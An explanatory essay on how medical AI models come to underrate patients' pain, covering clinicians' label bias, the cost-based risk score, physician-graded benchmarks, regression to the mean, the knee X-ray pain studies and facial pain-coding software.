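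Having a second AI model compare each note with the transcript may not reliably catch missing symptoms. In the companion paper's test, models scored pairs of notes, one complete and one with a planted error. They gave the flawed note the lower score 79% to 94% of the time when facts had been added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when a fact was missing, where guessing would give 50%. They did better when they first had to list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note, but even the more sensitive version of this method flagged only 37% of the notes with an omission. Human reviewers don't seem to have the same weakness. In an earlier experiment that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians caught planted omissions about as often as other errors.

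## How does a clinician's judgement become a model's error?

Suppose developers train a model on the pain ratings that clinicians enter in patients' records. A simple equation can describe how those ratings relate to what the patients report:

c = a + k·s − d·G + noise

Here s is the patient's self-report from 0 to 10, and c is the clinician's rating, which becomes the label. The constant a shifts every rating up or down. If k is below 1, the clinician's rating rises by less than a point for each one-point increase in the patient's, which compresses the scale. G is 1 for patients in a particular group and 0 for everyone else, and d is the extra amount by which clinicians underrate that group. The noise is random variation between ratings, and it averages zero.

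With a = 0.9 and k = 0.7, clinicians rate a self-report of 3 as a 3 and a self-report of 8 as a 6.5, on average. If d is 1, they rate an 8 from someone in the group as a 5.5. These numbers are invented, but there is some evidence that clinicians compress the scale. In the emergency study *Differences in acute pain perception between patients and physicians*, doctors estimated the pain of 77 patients without asking for the patients' own scores. The doctors' scores had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 2.0 points, against 3.1 for the patients'. The best-fitting k is the doctors' standard deviation divided by the patients', multiplied by the correlation between their scores. A correlation can't exceed 1, so k was at most about 0.65.

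### Why more data does not remove the discount

Developers often train such a model to minimise the squared difference between its predictions and the labels. If three patients have identical inputs but labels of 5, 6 and 7, predicting 7 for all three gives squared errors that add up to 5. Predicting 6, the average, gives a total of 2, and any other prediction gives a larger total. So for patients with identical inputs, the model minimises its error by predicting their average label.

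With more data, the noise in that average shrinks towards zero, but a, k and d stay the same. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) proves a version of this for linear regression. Label errors average out if they are unrelated to the inputs and the true outcome, but errors that depend on them leave the estimates "biased and inconsistent", where "inconsistent" means that the estimates don't converge on the true values however much data there is.

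Giving the model the patient's score doesn't solve the problem either. Triage software trained on clinicians' ratings will learn to lower a patient's 8 to a 6.5, as clinicians do.

Suppose every patient reports an 8. Clinicians record 6.5 for group A, which is 80% of patients, and 5.5 for group B, the other 20%. The model's predictions depend on whether its inputs reveal each patient's group.

| | Group A | Group B | Average over all patients |
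|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Clinicians' label | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6.3 |
| Prediction if inputs reveal the group | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6.3 |
| Prediction if they do not | 6.3 | 6.3 | 6.3 |

Both models look unbiased when scored against the clinicians' labels, with an average error of zero. But their ratings average 1.7 points below patients' self-reports. The model that can identify the groups underrates group A by 1.5 points and group B by 2.5, while the other model underrates both groups by 1.7.

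An audit that trusts the labels could also get the fairness question backwards. Compared with the labels, the model that can't identify the groups rates B's pain 0.8 points too high and A's 0.2 points too low, so group A seems to be the one losing out. "Correcting" this would push B back down to 5.5. Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022), in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, report the same kind of mistake in simulations and real data: when labels are biased, looking for the group with the worst performance can pick out the wrong one. They also found that collecting more data can make the bias worse. (They define label bias as a mismatch that differs between groups, so d counts, but a discount applied equally to everyone does not.)

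Even leaving group B out of the training data would help B here, because the model would then predict 6.5 for everyone. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) found that this can happen with real datasets, even when the labels for a disadvantaged group are only fairly weakly biased. Excluding a group is still not a good policy, since a model trained without a group's data may fail that group in other ways, but the result shows that adding patients without checking their labels does little good.

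Of the two models in the table, the one that can identify the groups predicts the labels better, but its mean squared error against self-reports is worse (3.05 compared with 2.89). Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, proved a condition under which this happens. An extra input makes predictions of the true outcome worse if, among people who are otherwise alike, the predictions made with it are uncorrelated or negatively correlated with that outcome. The example meets this condition because everyone reports an 8, so group is unrelated to pain. If group B were in less pain, knowing the group could make the predictions more accurate.

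Removing race from a model's inputs may not hide it, since other inputs can reveal it. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) found that ambulance use differs by race among emergency patients with similarly urgent conditions. Language models treat arrival by ambulance as a sign of severity, so they may rate white patients as more urgent than equally ill patients of other races. Including race doesn't correct faulty labels either. In an example from *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023), risk scores that used race and ethnicity as inputs but were trained on an imperfect label underestimated risk in every group, most of all for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients.

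### Treatment, visits and cost as labels

Developers often have no rating to train a model on, so they use a proxy label, such as the drugs a patient received, the visits she made or the money her insurer spent. The discount d then includes everything that keeps a group from getting care, from a doctor's doubts to a lack of transport.

In the best-known case, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a commercial risk score that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses (*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, 2019). By industry estimates, such tools were applied to about 200 million people a year. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict how much each patient would cost the following year.

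The score predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, because they cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. At the threshold for automatic enrolment in the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Everyone in the study was insured, so lack of insurance can't explain the difference in cost. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest it may come from barriers such as transport and work, distrust of the health system, and the way doctors perceive Black patients, including their tolerance of pain.

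The researchers then trained three new models on the same data and changed only the label. They looked at the patients each model placed in the top 3% for risk.

| Label | Share of the top 3% who were Black |
|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% |

Training the model on chronic conditions instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those it picked. But the patients it picked accounted for only 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for those picked by the model trained on cost. A health system that mainly wants to save money might still prefer the cost label.

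Training a model on the number of visits would have been no safer. Black patients in the study made fewer outpatient visits a year than white patients (4.31 against 4.94) but nearly twice as many emergency visits (0.35 against 0.19). A model trained on outpatient visits could learn that Black patients need less care, while a model trained on emergency visits could learn that they need more.

Doctors didn't correct much of the bias either. They made the final decision on most patients, and 19.2% of the patients enrolled in the programme were Black. If patients had been chosen at random within each band of risk scores, at the same rates at which doctors enrolled them, 18.3% would have been Black.

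The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. With the researchers, it then replaced the cost label with an index that combined cost and health, and left the rest of the model unchanged. By one measure, this removed 84% of the bias. That is encouraging for pain, because developers could also change the label and keep the same kind of model, if they have patients' own pain scores.

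It is less clear how far the industry has followed. In April 2023, Obermeyer said in the Commonwealth Fund's *Can AI Improve Health Without Perpetuating Bias* that many algorithms used for this purpose still "have this huge bias". In June 2026, the health policy organisation KFF was still asking him about the industry's progress in its podcast *Is AI (Still) Biased?* Most of these products are proprietary, so outsiders can't easily count how many have changed their labels.

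### When physicians grade the answers

A language model that answers patients' questions produces text instead of a risk score, so developers need another way to tell good output from bad, such as asking physicians. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how models handle health conversations, scores each answer against a list of criteria. As *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains, each criterion states one expectation, such as sending the patient to more urgent care when necessary, and carries positive or negative points. The grader decides whether the answer meets the criterion.

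Physicians could not grade every answer themselves. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied HealthBench to Google's AI Overviews and used GPT-4.1 to judge 3,474 answers against a total of 41,180 criteria. OpenAI had checked this grader against 60,896 decisions by physicians using macro-F1, which averages how well the grader identifies criteria that were met and criteria that were not. A perfect score is 1. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, agreeing with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other.

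That is a sensible test of whether GPT-4.1 can stand in for a physician, but it can't detect a discount that physicians share. If we subtract one clinician's rating of a patient from another's, the terms a, k·s and d·G cancel, leaving only noise. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, also uses agreement among physicians as its reference point, so it can't detect a shared discount either.

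Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, found that the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Only 2.4% of the variation in grades came from some physicians being generally stricter than others. The physicians therefore had similar standards on average, which would be true whether they all judged correctly or all took severe symptoms too lightly. They disagreed more often on emergency referrals (25.8%), where playing down a symptom could do the most harm.

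The odds that physicians disagreed were about 2.5 times as high when a case lacked context or was ambiguously worded, but no higher when the medicine was uncertain. Stating clearly how bad the patient's symptoms are might therefore help physicians agree, though they could still agree in underrating them. Better automated graders won't correct an error that physicians share, because a grader that matches physicians more closely will also match their mistakes more closely. HealthBench Professional uses the newer GPT-5.4 as its grader, according to *When Rubrics Fail* (2026).

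Underestimation could enter a benchmark this way, but there is no direct evidence that it has done so in HealthBench. The physicians judged answers to written conversations and did not rate anyone's pain. They read the patient's own words and could not see how comfortable she looked, so they may have discounted her account less than they would have on a ward. People who have the symptom could grade the same answers to show whether they find them too relaxed. Finding out matters even more if developers use physicians' grades for training as well as testing, because the model will learn to write whatever earns points.

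### Underestimation nobody taught

A model can underrate severe pain even if every label is the patient's own score. Consider a model that predicts patients' KOOS pain scores from knee X-rays and explains 16% of the variance. The X-ray leaves out much of what makes a knee hurt. If two patients have similar X-rays but very different pain, the model gives both a score near the average for such X-rays, so it underrates the pain of the patient who hurts more and overrates the other's.

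A short calculation gives the size of the effect for a calibrated model, meaning one whose predictions are right on average, so that patients with a predicted score of 70 average 70. Each self-report is then the prediction plus an error that is uncorrelated with the prediction, so the covariance between predictions and self-reports equals the variance of the predictions. Dividing this by the variance of the self-reports gives R², which is also the slope of the line that predicts the model's output from the self-report. So a patient whose self-report is z standard deviations worse than average is predicted, on average, to be only R²·z standard deviations worse.

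In the knee data, the standard deviation of pain scores was 16.2 points, so a patient whose pain is 32.4 points worse than average is two standard deviations worse. The model will typically predict that she is 0.16 × 2 = 0.32 standard deviations worse, or about 5.2 points. This understates her pain by about 27 points, even though nobody discounted it.

This is regression to the mean, which is not specific to medicine. *Predicting the global far-infrared SED of galaxies via machine learning techniques* (2019) describes a model that overestimates the smallest values and underestimates the largest, and states that this is "not a bias". Lee and Chen (2024), in *A Systematic Bias of Machine Learning Regression Models and Its Correction*, call the same pattern a systematic bias. They point to models that estimate age from brain scans, whose estimates are too low for old people and too high for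 young people.

The two papers group patients differently, one by predicted score and the other by how much pain they are in. A doctor can trust a predicted score as the average for patients with that prediction, even though the model tends to underrate patients in severe pain.

A correction can stretch the predictions back out, but it makes them less accurate. In one of Lee and Chen's simulations, their correction removed about 70% of the distortion in the slope for one type of model, but increased the model's typical error by 18%. That might be a good trade-off for a tool used to find patients in severe pain.

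Regression to the mean can also make a model underestimate pain more in one group than another, even when it is trained on unbiased labels. Suppose group C reports an average pain of 6 and group D an average of 4, and a model can identify the groups but explains only 16% of the variance in pain within each. A patient in group C who reports an 8 gets a prediction of about 6.3, while a patient in group D who reports an 8 gets about 4.6. The model is calibrated for both groups, yet it underrates the first patient's pain by about 1.7 points and the second's by about 3.4.

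The discount in clinicians' labels adds to this. Take a = 0.9 and k = 0.7 again, and suppose that patients report 5 on average and the inputs explain half the variance in their reports. For patients who report an 8, the self-report predicted from the inputs averages only 6.5. Clinicians would record a 6.5 as about 5.5, so a model trained on their labels predicts about 5.5 for these patients. Clinicians who met the same patients would have rated them 6.5, so the model underrates these patients more than the clinicians it learned from do.

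We can tell inherited underrating from regression to the mean by averaging the gap between predicted and reported pain over all patients. Regression to the mean makes predictions too low for severe pain and too high for mild pain, so the errors cancel in the average. Inherited underrating generally makes the average prediction too low. This test works only if the patients resemble those in the training data. If a pain clinic uses a model trained in general practice, the model will underrate its patients' pain on average, even if the training labels were perfect, because most of them are in far worse pain than the average patient it was trained on.

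### The same effect in studies of clinicians

Regression to the mean can also make clinicians seem to underrate pain more as it gets worse. *Comparing methods of measurement* (Bland and Altman, 1995) shows how misleading this effect can be, using 200 blood pressure readings taken on both the arm and the finger. When Bland and Altman compared the difference between the readings with the arm reading, the finger device seemed to read relatively lower as pressure rose (correlation −0.14). When they used the finger reading instead, the same data showed the opposite trend (0.44).

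The figures in *Agreement of pain assessment between nurses and patients in the Emergency Department* allow a rough version of the same exercise. Patients averaged 8.24 and nurses 6.77, with standard deviations of 2.20 and 2.36 and a correlation of 0.53. If the scores follow a straight line, the gap should look like this:

| Patients grouped by | Score | Expected score from the other side | Gap |
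|---|---|---|---|
| Their own score | 6 | Nurse: 5.5 | 0.5 |
| Their own score | 10 | Nurse: 7.8 | 2.2 |
| The nurse's score | 5 | Patient: 7.4 | 2.4 |
| The nurse's score | 9 | Patient: 9.3 | 0.3 |

Underestimation grows with severity when patients are grouped by their own scores, but shrinks when they are grouped by the nurse's. The average gap is 1.47 points either way, because it is the difference between the two averages. The choice of grouping therefore doesn't affect evidence that clinicians underrate pain in general, as long as a study includes patients at all levels of pain. The Michigan study of breast radiotherapy counted missed symptoms only among women who had reported substantial ones, so regression to the mean probably raised its rates somewhat.

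Bland and Altman recommend comparing the gap with the average of the two ratings instead. The trend among the nurses then almost disappears, because their scores were about as spread out as the patients'. The trend remains in the study of 77 patients, where the doctors' scores varied much less than the patients' did. But the patients' scores could also be more spread out because patients used the scale less consistently than doctors.

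Nurses gave patients who reported a 10 about 7.8 on average. Whether they did so from habit or by chance matters for judging the nurses, but it doesn't change what a model learns from their ratings. A model that has only the patient's 10 to go on will learn to answer 7.8.

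## What changes when a model is trained on patients' own pain scores?

Developers can avoid copying clinicians' ratings by using patients' own pain scores as the labels. Ziad Obermeyer, whose team had exposed the flaw in the cost-based risk score, and Eric Topol of Scripps Research argued for this in the *Lancet* in May 2021. As Pearson reports in *Want less bias in medical AI?*, they thought patients' input could make medical AI less biased and advance clinical science. In a passage quoted in *Patients and AI* (2021), they suggested that linking patients' reports of pain to features on an X-ray might reveal more about what causes pain. Their main example was a study of knee X-rays by Pierson and colleagues (2021), which Obermeyer had worked on.

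The X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a US government-funded study of people aged 45 to 79 who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. The researchers used data from 4,172 participants, collected at up to five visits over four years. They counted each knee at each visit as a separate observation, for a total of 36,369.

Radiologists had already given the X-rays a Kellgren-Lawrence grade, which runs from 0 (no visible osteoarthritis) to 4 (severe) and reflects signs such as bony spurs and a narrowed gap between the bones. The scale goes back to 1957 and a small study in an English mill town. It measures damage, not pain, so a radiologist who gives a low grade to a very painful knee hasn't underrated the pain. But a surgeon who relies on the grade may conclude the pain comes from somewhere else.

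Patients had also filled in the KOOS pain questionnaire, on which lower scores are worse. Black patients scored 10.6 points worse on average than the other patients, 97% of whom were white. That is a large difference given the standard deviation of 16.2. The median Black patient was in more pain than three quarters of the others. Earlier research had found that the grade explains little of this difference, which seemed to point to causes outside the knee, such as stress. The researchers wanted to know whether the difference instead came from something in the knee that the grade doesn't measure.

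The researchers trained a neural network on 25,049 of the observations and tested it on the other 11,320, which came from 1,295 different patients. Its only input was the X-ray, and it was trained mainly to predict the patient's pain score. They also trained it to predict the radiologists' grade and 18 other features that radiologists score, hoping this would steer it towards medically meaningful patterns. Radiologists' judgements therefore still shaped the model somewhat, although the researchers chose the final version by how well it predicted pain.

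They also trained a network of the same design to predict the radiologists' grade, and its predictions matched the grades closely (R² of 0.87). They didn't report how much of the racial gap in pain this network explained, but because it matches the grade so closely, it would presumably explain about as little as the grade does.

### How a model "accounts for" a gap

To measure the gap, the researchers fitted this equation:

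pain = α + β × severity + γ × Black

"Black" is 1 for Black patients and 0 for everyone else, so γ is the difference in pain between Black and other patients with the same severity. Without a severity measure in the equation, γ is the full 10.6 points. It falls to 9.7 when the measure is the radiologists' grade, which accounts for about 9% of the gap, and to 6.1 when the measure is the network's prediction, which accounts for about 43% (95% confidence interval 33% to 56%). The researchers did the same for patients with household incomes below $50,000 and for those without a college degree.

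| Gap in pain between | Unadjusted | After adjusting for the grade | After adjusting for the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 points | 9.7 (9% accounted for) | 6.1 (43%) |
| Lower- and higher-income patients | 4.2 | 3.5 (16%) | 2.9 (32%) |
| Patients without and with a degree | 5.3 | 4.9 (8%) | 3.7 (30%) |

The network also predicted individual patients' pain better than the grade did, but neither predicted it well. The network explained 16% of the variation in pain scores and the grade explained 10%. Kelli Allen, who studies racial differences in osteoarthritis pain at the University of North Carolina, told The Science Writer that X-rays "are never going to map on perfectly with the pain experience" (*A.I. Tool Narrows Pain Disparity for Black Patients with Knee Osteoarthritis*).

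Training on patients' scores did not make the model's errors equal between groups either. The published figures imply that it predicted pain about 5 points worse for Black patients than for the others, when their own scores were 10.6 points worse. Measured against self-reports, it therefore still underrated Black patients' pain by 5 to 6 points relative to everyone else's. This gap again comes from regression to the mean, not from the labels, because an X-ray contains so little information about pain.

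A model trained on patients' own pain scores can still miss almost all of the patients in the most pain. In *An Algorithmic Approach to Understanding Osteoarthritic Knee Pain* (2023), Hill, Byrum and colleagues trained networks on X-rays and pain scores from the same collection and explained 14% of the variation in the scores. One version classified knees by whether their score was below 50, where lower scores mean more pain. Only 4% of the test knees scored that low. The network was right 95.5% of the time but identified only 4 of the 472 knees in that group, and a program that always answered "no" would have been right slightly more often. Accepting a "yes" at less than 50% confidence could have caught more of these knees, but with more false alarms.

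### Leaving Black patients out of the training data

The knee researchers retrained their network after removing every Black patient from the training data. For comparison, they trained five networks on datasets of the same size, made by removing randomly chosen non-Black patients instead. The network trained without Black patients reduced the racial gap 2.3 times as much as the radiologists' grade did, or by roughly 20% of the original gap. The other five averaged 4.9 times as much, or a little over 40%.

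When the model was trained on patients' own pain scores, leaving Black patients out of the training data made it work less well for them. If labels are biased against a group, leaving that group out can instead help it. Collecting more varied data is therefore much more useful once the labels are sound.

### Who might qualify for a new knee

The network's prediction is more useful for measuring how much painful damage a knee contains than for measuring how much the knee hurts. A doctor can ask the patient about her pain, and her answer will be far better than a prediction that explains 16% of the variation. A measure of damage could affect who gets surgery, because patients with higher grades are more likely to get a knee replacement in practice, even though official guidelines require only some visible damage.

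To simulate this decision, the researchers first counted a knee as potentially eligible if its pain score was 86.1 or lower and its grade was 3 or 4. Then they replaced the grade with the network's prediction, setting the cutoff so that the same total number of knees counted as severely damaged.

| | Eligible using the grade | Eligible using the network |
|---|---|---|
| Black patients' knees | 11% | 22% |
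| Lower-income patients' knees | 10% | 13% |
| Knees of patients without a degree | 9% | 14% |

The share of Black patients' knees that were in "severe" pain but not eligible for surgery fell from 51% to 40%. However, the cutoff for severe pain was low. It was a KOOS score of 86.1, which corresponds to 5 out of a possible 36 points across nine questions. A patient could reach it by choosing the second-mildest answer to five questions and the mildest answer to the other four. Hill and Byrum's team used the same cutoff but called pain beyond it "symptomatic", which seems more accurate. Many of these patients would probably not want an operation.

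The researchers call this part of their work speculative. They did not observe how surgeons made decisions, and they could not test whether using the network would leave patients better off. They also report that Black patients in the same data had 0.78 times the odds of having knee surgery and 2.17 times the odds of taking opioids, compared with other patients. If Black patients' extra pain comes from damage that the grade misses, some of them are taking opioids for a problem that surgery might fix. If it comes from something else, operating on more of them could put them through major surgery that doesn't relieve their pain.

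### Is the pain in the knee?

Jure Leskovec, one of the researchers, told ScienceBlog that they had shown "the pain is, in fact, in the knee, not somewhere else". The paper concludes only that "much of" the pain of disadvantaged patients stems from the knee. Even if we accept the 43% figure at face value, more than half of the racial gap remains unexplained.

The larger problem is that a network can predict something from a knee X-ray without detecting anything wrong with the knee. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) showed this by training networks of the same type, on X-rays from the same collection, to predict which patients avoided beer or refried beans. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a network scores a randomly chosen avoider higher than a randomly chosen consumer. The networks reached 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans, where guessing would give 0.5.

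The networks that predicted from knee X-rays whether patients ate beans used shortcuts, meaning patterns in the images that correlate with the answer for reasons unrelated to the knee. According to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, these included differences in X-ray equipment and markers of the clinic where the X-ray was taken. In *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) identified the clinic from these X-rays with over 95% accuracy and found that patients and their outcomes differed considerably between clinics. A network that recognises the clinic can therefore use it to help guess how patients are doing. Shortcuts are also difficult to remove, because when the Dartmouth team stopped a network from using one, it learned another.

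Hill and Schilling had themselves drawn the stronger conclusion in 2023, when they argued that the pain an X-ray can predict sets a minimum for how much of that pain structural problems in the knee explain. They had even cropped their images tightly around the joint to remove marks left by particular clinics. A year later they warned that such predictions need much more scrutiny before anyone announces a new medical finding.

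The beer result means that the conclusion about pain depends on how well the researchers ruled out shortcuts, and they checked for several. It doesn't show that the pain network relied on shortcuts. Knee damage is an obvious cause of knee pain, whereas there is no reason to expect a knee to reveal someone's diet.

The best check against clinic shortcuts was to train the network on four of the five recruitment sites and test it on the fifth, repeating this for each site. Marks specific to one clinic can't improve predictions at a clinic outside the training data. On average, the network still explained 13% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade, and accounted for 31% of the racial gap, compared with 7%. Clinic marks therefore probably don't explain most of the result, but 31% is a safer estimate than 43% for a model used in a new hospital.

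The researchers also tested whether predictions still tracked pain among otherwise similar patients. A one-point difference in the prediction went with a 0.94-point difference in reported pain. When they adjusted for site, visit, age, sex, weight, past knee injuries, whether patients drank, and several other factors, this fell only to 0.77, so the predictions reflected more than these factors.

It is harder to rule out that the network relied on recognising patients' race. *Reading Race* (2021) reports that networks can do this from several kinds of medical image, including limb X-rays. A hypothetical network could copy the radiologists' grade and add four points of pain for every patient it recognised as Black. By a rough calculation from the published figures, it would explain about 14% of the variation in pain and account for about 46% of the racial gap, compared with 16% and 43% for the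 real network. It would perform almost as well without having found any damage that radiologists had missed.

The real network can't have been that crude, because it predicted pain better than the grade did among Black patients and among non-Black patients separately. After the researchers adjusted for race, income and education, each additional point of predicted pain still corresponded to 0.83 points of reported pain. But these checks compare patients within a group. A network could detect real damage within each group and still add a few points for patients it recognised as Black, which would inflate the share of the gap it accounted for.

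The retraining experiment offers better evidence on this point. A network trained without Black patients still accounted for about 20% of the gap, which recognising race can't explain, because the network couldn't have learned that Black patients report more pain. Adding Black patients to the training data raised the figure to over 40%, either because the network learned to spot damage that is more common in their knees or because it learned to recognise race. A cleaner test would be to subtract each group's average pain from the labels before training, so that recognising a patient's race would no longer improve the predictions.

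The researchers also made a heatmap of the regions that most affected a prediction, and it highlighted the joint. This is weak evidence, since *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* points out that the refried-bean network had heatmaps too. *Mask of Truth*, a study of shortcuts in medical images, warns that a model can focus on the correct region but use the wrong feature within it. A network whose heatmap centres on the joint could have detected damaged cartilage, or a bone shape that varies with age or ancestry.

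MRI scans give some reason to doubt that hidden damage explains so much of the racial gap. For the 22% of observations with an MRI, radiologists' MRI scores accounted for 2% of the gap, while the network accounted for 52% using only the X-rays. We might expect MRI to reveal more of the damage, because it shows cartilage and bone marrow problems that X-rays can't show directly. However, the researchers had reduced each MRI to ten yes-or-no variables, which discards a lot of detail. *Identifying significant structural factors associated with knee pain severity* also compared the two types of scan and found, unexpectedly, that scored X-ray features were slightly better than MRI scores at assessing pain. Radiologists' scoring systems may leave out the features that cause pain.

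The network's ability to predict later pain and X-ray damage counts in its favour. Among patients with the same pain at the start, those whose predictions were one standard deviation worse had 1.5 times the odds of severe pain at later visits. Their X-rays also worsened slightly more, by 0.07 standard deviations on the radiologists' scale. A shortcut such as recognising poorer patients could explain why the network predicted later pain, but it is a less natural explanation for why it predicted later damage.

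The evidence makes it likely that knee X-rays contain information about pain that the standard grade leaves out, and that some of the racial gap in pain comes from the knee. It doesn't establish that this share is 43%. The researchers couldn't identify which features the network uses, and they wanted others to test it in different populations before anyone relies on it.

### Tests on other patients

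Gichoya and Celi (2021) discussed the study in *Beyond the AJR*, published in a radiology journal. Judy Gichoya, a radiologist at Emory University in Atlanta and a co-author of the work on recognising race, had begun to assemble a larger and more diverse collection of X-rays to test such networks. She also planned to compare radiologists' detailed notes with the networks' predictions to learn what the networks were detecting.

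*Emory Knee Radiograph Dataset* (Price, Adleberg and colleagues, 2024) describes 503,261 X-rays of 83,011 patients from four hospitals, and 40% of the patients are African American. The original study's test set had only about 200 Black patients, compared with more than 33,000 at Emory. Black patients at Emory reported average knee pain of 4.7 out of 10, and white patients 3.6. That gap is about a third of a standard deviation, half the gap in the original study. All the Emory patients had an X-ray as part of their care, so they may be more alike than volunteers who were only at risk of knee disease.

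The Emory dataset is large, but it has limits for directly repeating the study. Its pain scores are single numbers from routine care, not answers to a full questionnaire. Staff typed in where the pain was, and when they wrote "lower extremity", the researchers could not tell whether they meant the knee. The grades came from a network developed at Duke University, which had matched the recorded grade for 76% of knees in another collection but has not been systematically checked on the Emory images. Repeating the original comparison with these grades would mean comparing a network trained on patients' scores with one that imitates radiologists.

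In a 2025 conference abstract, *Leveraging Pre-trained Medical Image Embeddings for Knee Pain Score Prediction*, Emory researchers Chavoshi, Dapamede and colleagues used the collection to test four approaches to predicting pain. They used 33,138 images from 17,157 patients who had reported their pain within a week of the X-ray. The predictions were off by an average of 2.0 to 2.2 points on the 0–10 scale. Always guessing 5 would be off by an average of 2.7 points if patients' scores were spread evenly from 0 to 10, and by less if most scores were near the middle. The X-rays may therefore have made the predictions only a little better than guessing.

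The networks somewhat underrated older patients' pain, but their errors varied only slightly by race and sex. The small variation by race and sex is encouraging, though Chavoshi and colleagues did not test how much of the difference in pain between Black and white patients the networks accounted for, or whether the networks did better than the grade.

Nobody seems to have repeated that test in a separate group of patients. *PAINT* (October 2026), a paper on how language models represent pain, still cited only the 2021 study for the finding that training on patients' reports explains more of the racial gap. That is thin support, after nearly six years, for a result that people often cite as proof that better labels can make medical AI fairer.

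The Emory records support the idea that surgery depends more on the X-ray than on the patient's pain. *Racial disparities in pain and total knee arthroplasty across knee osteoarthritis phenotypes* (Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues, 2026) used a program to sort 20,030 patients with knee osteoarthritis into three groups by age, pain, X-ray grade and other illnesses. Patients in one group had severe pain (8.1 out of 10 on average) but only moderate knee damage, and 54% of them were Black. Patients in another group were older, with more damage and less pain (4.0), and 29% of them were Black.

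Within a year of the X-ray, 12.6% of the group in severe pain had a knee replaced, compared with 20.1% of the group with more damage. When the researchers adjusted for other differences, a one-standard-deviation increase in the damage grade doubled the rate of surgery. The same increase in pain raised it by only 5%, a difference that could have been due to chance. White patients had surgery at 1.5 times the rate of Black patients, but the researchers had no data on insurance, income or whether patients wanted an operation.

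The 2021 study suggests that patients like those in the group with severe pain may have damage that the grade misses, and that some might benefit from surgery. By contrast, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues propose early pain management and referral for pain that arises in the nervous system, instead of repeated treatments aimed at the joint. Both teams take the patients' scores seriously, but pain scores can't settle which team is right because they don't identify the cause of the pain.

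## Can a model read pain from a face?

A knee X-ray reveals only a little about how much the knee hurts. A face should reveal more, because people often grimace in pain. Since the 2000s, researchers have been building software to detect such expressions, mainly to help people who cannot describe their pain, such as infants and people with severe dementia. *Beyond the Pain Scale* (Cole, 2026) describes a project at the University of Virginia, where Cori Espelien is developing software that detects and classifies pain from the face.

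Most of these systems learn from pain scores that trained coders assign when they watch the videos. They therefore learn how much pain a person shows, which may differ from how much she feels.

### From a video to a pain score

A typical system finds the face in each frame of a video, marks points around the eyes, eyebrows and mouth, and corrects for the position of the head. It then estimates how strongly particular facial muscles are contracting and combines these estimates into a pain score. Some networks compute the score directly from the image, but they still need labelled videos to learn from.

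The labels usually come from the Facial Action Coding System, published in 1978, which breaks any expression into 44 basic movements. According to Prkachin and Hammal, coders need about 100 hours to learn the system and about 100 minutes to code one minute of video. No ward could do this routinely, which is the main reason for automating the coding.

Prkachin and Solomon (2008), in *The structure, reliability and validity of pain expression*, used the system on 129 people with shoulder pain and found that several facial movements distinguished painful arm exercises from painless ones. The Prkachin-Solomon pain intensity score (PSPI) adds up the movements most closely tied to pain:

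PSPI = brow lowering + the stronger of cheek raising and eyelid tightening + the stronger of nose wrinkling and upper-lip raising + eye closure

Coders rate each movement from 0 to 5, except eye closure, which they rate 0 or 1, so the maximum score is 16. Suppose a man lowers his brow (3), raises his cheeks (2), tightens his eyelids (4), raises his upper lip (2) and shuts his eyes (1). His score is 3 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 10. The cheeks don't count because the eyelids moved more.

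Marking muscle movements depends less on the coder's opinion than judging how much pain someone seems to be in. *From Deception to Perception* (2025) used deepfakes and found that judgements of pain shift with a face's apparent race and age. The formula still ignores what the patient says, though. A woman in agony whose face doesn't move scores 0, and a man squinting into the sun could score several points.

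### Twenty-five people with sore shoulders

Researchers can compare the face score with patients' own ratings in the UNBC-McMaster Shoulder Pain Expression Archive, which about 41% of studies in the field had used by 2019. It contains 200 videos of 25 people. According to *A Pain Assessment Framework based on multimodal data and Deep Machine Learning* (2025), participants either moved a sore arm as far as they could bear or let a physiotherapist move it. Each video comes with the coders' PSPI scores, an observer's overall rating from 0 to 5 and the patient's own ratings, including one on a 10-point scale.

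Two observers' ratings of these videos agreed more closely with each other (a correlation of 0.80) than with the patient's own ratings (0.66), as clinicians' ratings do when they grade cancer patients' symptoms. Xu and de Sa, in *Exploring Multidimensional Measurements for Pain Evaluation using Facial Action Units*, also found that the PSPI tracked the observer's rating more closely than the patient's.

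They then tested how well different methods could estimate a patient's own rating, after converting all the scores to the same 0–10 range.

| Method | Average error, in points | Correlation with the patient's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing the average every time | 2.44 | None |
| Model using only the video | 1.95 | 0.55 |
| Human observer | 1.76 | 0.66 |
| Model using coders' marks | 1.73 | 0.67 |
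| Average of the observer and the model using coders' marks | 1.48 | 0.71 |

The model that used coders' marks did about as well as the observer, but a hospital would need trained coders to run it. The video-only model, from *Pain Evaluation in Video using Extended Multitask Learning from Multidimensional Measurements* (2020), is closer to what a hospital could use, but it did worse than the observer. Averaging its estimates with the observer's still reduced the error to 1.58 points, so the model must have detected something the observer missed.

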